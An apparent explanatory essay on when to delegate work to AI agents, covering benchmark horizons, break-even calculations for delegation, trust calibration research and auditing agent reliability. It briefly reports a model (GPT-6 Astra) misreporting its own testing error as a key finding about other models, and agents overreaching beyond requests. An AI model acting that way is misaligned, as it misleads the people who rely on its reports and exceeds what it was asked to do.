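Models also tend to do well at work that is easy to check. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics. A program can check answers in both fields, so companies can train models by rewarding correct answers. This is much harder for tasks where nobody can score the answer quickly, such as choosing products.

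### Best and dependable performance

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets and how many of them must succeed. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance of success in all n attempts = pⁿ

If a model has a 70% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will solve the task at least once in three attempts 97% of the time, but all three times only 34% of the time. The 97% reflects the model's best performance, while the 34% reflects how dependable it is. A user who starts one run and leaves it unattended has a 70% chance of success.

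In practice, attempts at the same task aren't independent, because some tasks are beyond the model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

### What agents can do now

METR's time horizons are usually quoted at 50% success, so a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about one hour.

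A user who wants better odds has to give the agent shorter tasks. METR estimates horizons by fitting a logistic curve to each agent's results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) cites METR's figures for GPT-5, a 2025 model, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. That makes b about 0.8. With the same b, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 95% horizon of about 45 minutes. The figures for the 27-hour model are only illustrative, because b differs between models.

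The horizons are also uncertain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that systematic errors in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The rate of improvement was much more robust.

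Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. A user choosing between a 5-minute job and a 25-minute one should therefore consider the kind of work more than its length.

Agents do less well on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

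Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees, and a score of 100% means it could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in the October round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% in November, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the standard on any task.

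That sounds worse than it is, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. A score of 82% also means much of the work was acceptable. But some mistakes were serious. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

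The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid freelance projects and measures how often their results are judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but Claude Fable 5.2's work on these projects is still worse than a professional's more often than not.

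*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on 206 deliberately hard tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall with 19.3%, although safety filters that block some requests lowered its score. It was weak at software engineering, so the model at the top of a general ranking may be the wrong choice for a particular job.

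Agents' success rates can vary widely between kinds of work, even within one company. By OpenAI's figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, which runs a model after training.

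Success on a company's everyday work may also drop at shorter task lengths than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that agents can do with 80% success. Estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as the length in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. The METR-based estimates are extrapolations, so the ratios are rough, but they are still a good reason not to plan a night's work around the 27-hour figure.

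### When delegation saves time

Delegation can save time even when the agent often fails. Let S be the time it takes to write the brief, R the time to review the result, H the time to do the task by hand, and p the agent's chance of success. If the user notices every failure and redoes the task by hand, delegating takes this much of their time on average:

S + R + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H when

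p > (S + R) ÷ H

Suppose the brief takes half an hour, the review takes 45 minutes, and the task itself would take the user four hours. The break-even success rate is 1.25 ÷ 4, or 31%. At an 80% success rate, the user spends about two hours on average instead of four. This calculation leaves out the agent's running costs and any harm from delay.

The value of p has to come from similar work. With these times, a user would gain from an agent that succeeds 46% of the time and lose from one that succeeds 25% of the time, and OpenAI found both rates among its own tasks. (How people come to know an agent's success rate is a separate problem.)

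The rule is too strict when the user can repair a failed result instead of starting over. In this example, if repairs never take more than two and three-quarter hours, delegation never loses time, even if the agent never gets the task completely right. Many of the results in Epoch's test might be worth having if they can be repaired within that limit. Reusing a brief also helps. If the same half-hour brief serves ten monthly reports, it adds only three minutes to each, and the break-even rate falls to 20%.

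But the rule is too generous when review misses failures. Let m be the share of failures that the user misses, and C the hours each one eventually costs. The condition becomes

p > 1 − (H − S − R) ÷ ((1 − m) × H + m × C)

The table gives the break-even success rate for the same four-hour task:

| Eventual cost of a missed failure | Review misses 10% of failures | Review misses 25% | Review misses 50% |
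|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 20 hours | 51% | 66% | 77% |
| 100 hours | 80% | 90% | 95% |

In the top row, a missed failure wastes no more time than redoing the task, so missing it makes no difference. In the bottom row, even an agent that succeeds on 75% of tasks loses the user time on average. If the user can catch 90% of failures in that row instead of half, the break-even rate falls from 95% to 80%. If the better review takes an extra half hour, the rate rises only to 83% or 84%.

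These figures assume that the user never makes a mistake when doing the task by hand, so they overstate how reliable the agent must be. Suppose the user would also make an unnoticed 100-hour mistake one time in twenty. If review misses a quarter of the agent's failures, the break-even rate drops from 90% to 76%. For tedious work such as copying 3,000 addresses, the person may well be less reliable than the agent.

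### Reshaping the task

A job that doesn't suit an agent often contains parts that do. Suppose the office manager wants to know which products to drop from the catalogue. An agent could make a list overnight, but it doesn't know that one slow seller is kept to please the wholesaler's oldest customer. The manager could instead ask for a table showing each product's sales over two years, its profit margin and which customers buy it. In the morning, the manager chooses which products to drop, and a second run removes them from the catalogue.

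Epoch's results support splitting work this way. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In the November round, the models also had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by humans. So an agent can produce the options, but a person should choose between them, especially if one is the person's own draft.

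A vague job can become suitable for an agent if its result is made testable. Osmani advises against goals such as "improving user experience in general" and gives the example of making a web page ready to use in under a second instead. A program can measure that, so the agent can keep trying until it succeeds. But it could reach the target by removing half the page, so the user should add a second test, for example that every product and price still appears.

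Asking for several candidates uses the model's best performance instead of its average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly the user can tell good candidates from bad ones. Suppose each attempt at the four-hour task has a 40% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The table shows the user's average total time, including redoing the task by hand if every attempt fails:

| How the user finds a good result | One candidate | Three candidates |
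|---|---|---|
| Reviews every candidate in full | 3.65 hours | 3.61 hours |
| An automatic test rejects the bad ones, and the user reviews one that passed | 3.20 hours | 1.95 hours |

Without a quick test, reviewing the extra candidates uses up nearly all the gain. For design work, a glance at each candidate may be a good enough test. Extra candidates don't help with tasks the model can't do at all. Among Cotra's 19 tasks, they would have helped with the ten that Claude Opus 4.6 solved only some of the time, but not with the five it never solved.

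The user can also adjust the effort setting. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic recommends high effort for most tasks, the next level up for the most demanding ones, and medium or low effort for routine work. At higher effort, the model may gather more information and deliberate longer than a routine task needs. Speed matters less in an overnight run than in a chat, so there is one less reason to choose low effort. Switching models may be better than changing the setting. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Anthropic's advice to use Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort by default and keep Claude Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects. Mowshowitz considers this sensible for people who use a lot of tokens, but thinks others are better off not having to think about it.

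Parallel subagents suit work that divides into independent parts. If 400 supplier contracts need checking for renewal dates, ten subagents can take 40 each. Osmani warns against running agents on overlapping parts, because they make the same decisions separately and their changes conflict. He suggests giving each agent its own files and starting with jobs that mostly involve reading. The subagents also need the same definitions. If some record the date a contract ends and others record the last day to cancel it, the combined list will be unreliable. One agent could do the first ten contracts so that the user can check the results and put the definition into the instructions for the rest.

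More agents also produce more work for people to judge. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Rakuten, reports that agents there close issues roughly ten times faster, but that human judgement has become the constraint. If reviewing one subagent's contracts takes 20 minutes, reviewing the contracts from ten takes more than three hours, however quickly the agents finish.

### Are easy tasks a poor test?

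Users who give an agent only safe, easy work may underestimate what it can do. Anthropic tells developers that the teams with the best results give Claude Fable 5 their hardest unsolved problems, and that "testing it only on simpler workloads tends to undersell its capability range". Anthropic recommends starting with a task harder than the user would have given an earlier model, and having the model scope the task and ask questions before doing the work.

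Anthropic earns more when customers use its most expensive model for long jobs, but the argument is sound. If an old model and a new one both do a task well, the user learns nothing about what the new one adds. Kan and colleagues similarly argue that most people who judge models on social media don't work on problems hard enough to tell the best models apart.

Some hard tasks are also worth delegating under the break-even rule. Suppose a job takes 40 hours by hand, two hours to brief and four to review. The agent needs to succeed only 15% of the time to break even, and at 40% it saves ten hours on average. A half-hour job that takes ten minutes to brief and ten to review breaks even at 67%, and an agent that succeeds 95% of the time saves less than nine minutes on average. Someone who gives an agent only small jobs may reasonably conclude that it saves too little time to be worth using.

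The gain on the large job depends on noticing the failures, which is harder when the work is difficult. If review misses a quarter of them and each missed failure wastes 100 hours, the average saving falls from ten hours to one. So a difficult task is a good trial only if the user can check the answer and nothing depends on it yet.

Rakuten gives each new Claude model what its general manager Yusuke Kaji calls "stretch tasks". Kaji says the team had to break work into well-defined chunks for earlier models but can now give Claude Fable 5 whole tasks. This is a customer's account on the seller's site, and it includes no figures on how often those tasks succeed. The team tracks the share of tasks completed and the cost of each, sends Claude Fable 5 only the work where its extra ability changes the outcome, and leaves the rest to smaller models.

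A user without Rakuten's resources could try the new model on a hard project they finished last year. They already know the right answer and where the difficulties were, so they can judge the agent's version quickly, and a failure does no harm. They should give the agent only the material they had at the start, because an agent that finds the finished report in the folder may copy it.

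## How people learn where to trust an agent

One successful trial shows that an agent can do a particular job. The user still has to decide which other jobs to give it, how closely to check the results, and whether what they learned will still apply when a new model arrives.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

The terms trust, reliance and reliability come from research on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Their "agent" can be a machine or another person. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person actually lets the automation do, and reliability is how often the automation does the job properly.

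People can rely on something they don't trust. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools and nearly half of those users didn't trust the output. People can also trust an agent but do the job by hand because writing the brief would take longer. How much a person delegates is therefore only a rough guide to how much they trust the agent, and it doesn't show whether the trust is justified.

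Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. As an example of too much trust, Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of too little trust, they describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. Too little trust is harder to notice, because nobody sees the work that the rejected machine would have done well.

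Someone's trust in an agent can match its average accuracy and still be wrong for every task. Suppose an agent gets 95% of a wholesaler's payment matching right and 65% of its customer emails, and does equal numbers of each. A manager who trusts it to be right 80% of the time will check the payments too much and the emails too little. That manager's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means trusting a system to different degrees for the different things it does. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as the system changes over time.

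Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on: what the automation has achieved so far (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). Users of an unattended agent judge it mostly by performance, because they didn't watch the process. Lee and See say that trust based on only one kind of information can be volatile. A single bad result may therefore put a user off an agent that is usually right.

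### What changes as people use an agent more

Anthropic's usage study, published in February 2026, compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops), while the most experienced users did so in about 9%.

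These findings are compatible because a user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, and so seldom needs to interrupt. Once users stop approving each action, they can only step in before the agent finishes by interrupting it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them, and may have a better sense of when to intervene.

The agent also stops by itself. In 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew with the complexity of the task. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. A model sorted the reasons for a sample of stops and interruptions, and these were the most common:

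| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
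| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

Many of these interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. Users sometimes stopped the agent because it was slow or because they already had what they needed. The rise from 5% to 9% could therefore reflect better supervision, less patience or both. The agent's own stops are also weak evidence of good judgement because, as Anthropic acknowledges, it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

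Other figures in the study show people giving agents more autonomy. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Among the company's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

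Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them or, in Lee and See's terms, that users trust them too little. This may well be true, but the conclusion is convenient for a company that sells agents, and long turns don't show that the work was good. However, in data from Anthropic's public interface, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones, though both figures are probably too high. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical, so people may supervise least where mistakes are hardest to find.

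### Do users learn to supervise better?

Experienced users could approve everything automatically more often than new users do even if nobody learned anything. Suppose 100 people start using an agent and 20 of them approve everything automatically from the first day. If those 20 all stay and 55 of the other 80 quit, the share who approve everything automatically rises from 20% to 44% (20 of the remaining 45) without anyone changing their behavior.

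Some selection of this kind is likely. The experience data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, so the most experienced group were unusually heavy users.

A person's 750th session often uses a newer model than their tenth, so approving more may be a sensible response to a better agent. The tasks also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. More ambitious work may require more interruptions, however skilled the user is. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so part of the increase in approvals may come from people finding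 the setting that turns this off.

A better test would follow the same people on similar tasks with one model and record how many of the agent's mistakes they stopped, how many they missed, and how often they interrupted good work. Without those figures, we can tell from the logs that heavy users supervise differently, but not whether they catch more mistakes.

Knowing the subject seems to help. In the later study, a model rated each user's expertise in the task and judged whether the session had succeeded. Novices reached verified success, which required evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. The comparison accounts for differences in the type and value of the work. However, the model rated expertise partly by whether the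 user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. If the effect is real, an agent that is reliable for one person may be less reliable for a colleague who knows the work less well.

### What engineers delegate first

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate work that was self-contained, easy to check, dull, or low-stakes. One gave Claude any throwaway code but kept conceptually difficult problems and design for themselves. Another rarely used it for tasks that would take less than ten minutes.

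Many of the engineers described handing over harder work over time. One had started with basic questions about the programming language Rust and now used Claude Code for all their coding. Another compared the process to learning to trust Google Maps, at first only on unknown routes, then on partly familiar ones, and eventually on the daily commute. That engineer now followed the app's detours and assumed it had checked all the options. But unlike a driver, who soon finds out whether they have arrived, an engineer may not discover a flaw in a program for months.

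The engineers mostly kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation. But many called this boundary a "moving target", and judging by the company's logs, it seems to have moved. Between February and August 2025, planning and design rose from 1% to 9.9% of Claude Code use. The longest chain of actions without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2.

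Even so, more than half the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, although they used Claude in 59% of it on average. They may have interpreted the phrase differently, some as no checking and others as light checking. A later survey asked Claude users the looser question of what share of their tasks AI could handle. About 33% of roughly 9,700 users said 30% to 60%, and another 14% said 60% to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. The two surveys don't show that full delegation has grown, because thinking an agent could do a task is different from leaving it to do the task.

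Some of the engineers gave Claude work in areas they didn't know well, as long as the work seemed simple, which saves a lot of effort. Others preferred areas they knew, where they could check the result. Users learn much less about an agent's reliability from unfamiliar work, because they may count a hidden failure as a success. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only somebody with experience would have seen the problem.

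Several engineers worried that delegating to Claude would erode the skills they needed to check its work. One sometimes did tasks by hand, even when Claude could do them, to stay in practice.

Anthropic acknowledges that its employees may have exaggerated the benefits because the survey wasn't anonymous, and that people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. But the account of how trust grew is plausible, and it shows that much of what people learn comes from the successes they happen to see.

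### Generalising from one success

Nobody can test an agent on every possible job, so people see it do one thing and infer what else it can do, as they would with a colleague. Such inferences are usually right about a person, because someone who can do university physics can normally do school arithmetic.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, but a program could learn to predict people's revisions. The program predicted that people change their minds more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one.

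Language models often didn't fit these patterns. Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question. It also kept track of football players' positions in one puzzle but failed a nearly identical one. In both cases, seeing the correct answer made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

The researchers then compared the predicted expectations with the real answers of eight models. When mistakes mattered little, GPT-4 matched the expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When mistakes mattered so much that a person would use a model only if at least 99% sure it would be right, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind even the small Alpaca 7B with 0.392. A more capable model can therefore do worse in practice if its successes lead people to use it where it fails.

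This is an early result, and the differences are very small where mistakes matter most. The models tested are old and answered single questions without tools. Newer agents may have fewer strange gaps in ability, but OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks show that their performance is still uneven. A manager who has watched an agent reconcile a year of payments perfectly has learned little about whether it can write a tactful reminder to a customer.

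### Plausible plans

People can come to trust an agent because of its plan, before it has done anything. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying by credit card and booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan and carried it out in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, step in while the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither.

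Three of the original plans were flawed and three were sound. The researchers scored how well participants' trust matched each plan's quality. Across the four groups, scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 for sound plans but from 0.03 to 0.27 for flawed ones. All four groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51. Someone who trusted every plan would average 0.5, since half the plans were sound. Participants did doubt some plans, but they doubted sound ones about as often as flawed ones.

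In one of the flawed plans, a single step contained two actions, and the agent missed one of the transactions. A reader could easily overlook this flaw because the step mentioned everything that had to happen. Nobody who was unable to edit the plan got the right result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Editing made the three sound plans slightly worse on average.

In another task, the agent often followed a correct plan but still chose a travel itinerary that didn't fit the request. Participants who could step in while the agent carried out the plan got the right result 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for the others.

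People who knew automatic assistants better trusted the agent more, and their trust in its results was slightly less accurate. The correlation is weak (−0.195), and the participants were online workers with only a few pence at stake on each task. The flawed plans were all in the riskier tasks, so the study can't fully separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of risk.

A trusting temperament had a similar weak association with less accurate trust in results. But in an older experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. So choosing a naturally suspicious person to review an agent's work may not help much.

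Repeated requests for approval can also teach people to approve without reviewing. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues that an agent's constant confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". This habit could produce an acceptance rate like the 93% that Anthropic reports. Felder and colleagues also cite research in which people who saw more pull requests from agents approved more of them and wrote fewer comments. Those reviewers may have been responding reasonably to better agents, or they may have become careless, since either could produce the same pattern.

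### Misjudging one's own speed

People can even be wrong about whether an agent saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

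| | Effect of AI on a task that takes an hour without it |
|---|---|
| What developers expected beforehand | 24% less time, or about 46 minutes |
| What they believed afterwards | 20% less time, or 48 minutes |
| What the researchers measured | 19% more time, or about 71 minutes |

Developers in the AI group didn't have to use AI. If they had known which tasks it would help with, they could have used it only for those and been no slower than without it. They therefore seem to have misjudged individual tasks as well as the overall effect. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer never sees how long a task takes both with and without AI.

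The trial involved attended work with early 2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. More than half the developers hadn't used Cursor before. We can learn little from the trial about how much time an unattended agent saves today, but it is strong evidence that people can use a tool for months and still be wrong about how much it helps.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had taken part before, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

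METR considers this very weak evidence about the size of the effect. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided listing tasks that AI could finish in two hours instead of twenty. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than it measured.

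A developer who kept believing in a 20% saving would have been wrong in early 2025 and perhaps about right a year later, even if they had learned nothing in between.

AI may also have benefits other than speed, because it can change which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard they would never have made by hand. For this reason, METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI. But the answers are still the workers' own estimates, so they may be wrong in the same way.

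### When the model changes

Some lessons people learned from older models are too pessimistic for a new one. Someone who learned in March 2025 that agents couldn't manage more than an hour of skilled work would now be far too cautious with most programming tasks.

Other lessons lead users to trust a new version too much. It may stop meeting some requirements that users never wrote down, as happened in the study by Yang and colleagues. It may also behave differently when it is unsure. If the old model always asked about unclear instructions, its user may assume the brief was clear when the new one asks no questions.

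The same applies to changes in the harness or the standing instructions. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the same model overreached far more often in one harness than in another, so experience with a model in one product may not apply in another. Lessons about the work itself last longer. The manager will still know which customers are easily offended and which totals have to agree, even if the company changes models.

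### Keeping a record by type of job

These findings suggest a practice, although nobody has tested it as a whole. The user starts with work that is easy to check and does little harm if it fails, and records the results separately for each type of job. Once the results justify it, the user checks less but still reviews a random sample. After a change of model, the user repeats part of this initial trial.

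The engineers at Anthropic already start with low-stakes work that they can check. The evidence supports starting with familiar work too, because a user who can't recognise a failure will record it as a success. Anthropic notes that in some fields, checking a result takes the same expertise as producing it. Users in law or medicine could therefore take much longer to build a useful record.

Separate records make it harder to generalise too far from one success. Suppose the manager at the wholesaler has reviewed 40 jobs in full:

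| Type of job | Jobs reviewed | Failures | What the manager might do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match payments to invoices | 30 | 0 | Check the totals every time and review some jobs in full |
| Draft reminders about overdue bills | 10 | 3 | Keep reading every draft |
| Both together | 40 | 3 | |

The combined failure rate is 7.5%, which isn't accurate for either type. But if the types are too narrow, none will have enough entries to be useful. It makes sense to start a new type when the agent needs different information or can fail in a different way. Matching payments in two currencies would probably be a new type, but matching them for a different month wouldn't.

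Users can set permissions by the same types. Approving everything automatically means trusting the agent with every kind of action, including kinds it has never attempted. In harnesses that allow it, the user can instead pre-approve the actions needed for payment matching and leave the rest restricted.

The entries should come from a review made at the time, because the developers in METR's trial misremembered the effect of AI even after recording their working times. It helps to note the date, the model and harness, any faults, and the minutes spent on the brief, the review and repairs. A user can test whether the agent saves time by copying the trial with ten similar tasks, though so few would reveal only a large difference. They have to list the tasks first, then toss a coin for each to decide whether they or the agent will do it, and stick to the outcome. Otherwise they will keep the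 most tedious tasks for the agent, as some of METR's participants did.

### What 20 successes prove

Suppose an agent has done 20 jobs of one type and the user found no failures. If f is the true failure rate and the jobs are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − f)²⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

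(1 − f)²⁰ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Even after 20 successes, the agent could still be failing at up to about 14% of these jobs. The true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero. If the agent does 50 such jobs a year, 14% would be seven failures, which may be fine for drafts that somebody reads before printing but is far too many for payments.

The limit is higher if the user's review misses some failures. If it misses a quarter of them, the user sees only 0.75 × f, so the limit has to be divided by 0.75:

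| Successes in a row | Highest likely failure rate | If review misses a quarter of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 19% |
| 59 | 5% | 7% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.3% |

Few people will review 299 jobs of one type before the model changes. Their own record with an agent can therefore justify lighter checking where a failure would waste an hour, but it isn't enough evidence that the agent can safely be left with work that must almost never go wrong. That work needs an enforced limit or a person's approval, however good the record looks.

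The jobs also have to resemble the ones that will follow. Twenty successes with the same tidy workbook show very little about how the agent will handle a messy one.

### Auditing after trust is established

Once the user stops reviewing every job, the record can become misleading. Counting unchecked jobs as successes would make the agent look more reliable the longer nobody checked its work, so the record should list them as unreviewed.

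The user should choose the jobs to review at random, preferably after the run, so that neither the brief nor the agent's work can depend on the choice. If they open only results that look odd, they will find the obvious failures and miss the silent ones, as people did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

Suppose the agent does 20 jobs a week and the user reviews four of them carefully. If something changes and the agent starts failing at one job in five, the chance that the sample contains at least one failure in the first week is

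1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

If the agent fails on one job in five, the user has a 93% chance of finding at least one failure within three weeks, provided they recognize every failure in the jobs they review. If the failure rate is only 5%, the chance is 46%. An audit like this is therefore slower to reveal a small change than a large one. It also protects only the few jobs that are reviewed. At the one-in-five rate, the agent would produce about 12 bad results in those three weeks, and the user would see two or three of them. Any job where a single failure would be serious still needs its own check.

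The reviewer can get careless too. A colleague could occasionally plant a mistake in a copy of the agent's work before the review, much as Yan planted unwanted requests. Over time, this would show roughly what share of failures the reviewer misses, which the user would otherwise have to guess.

To prepare for a change of model, the user can save about 20 finished jobs, each with its original material and the result they accepted. Running the new model on these takes far less time than waiting for 20 new jobs, and 20 successes again put the failure rate at no more than about 14%. If the new model fails at one type of job, the user goes back to reviewing every job of that type. The test should run on copies, and the model should not have access to real customers' inboxes or the accepted results.

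The user should also keep a few jobs in the test that the old model failed. Without them, the test could show only where the new model is worse, and the user might go on doing work by hand that the agent can now do.
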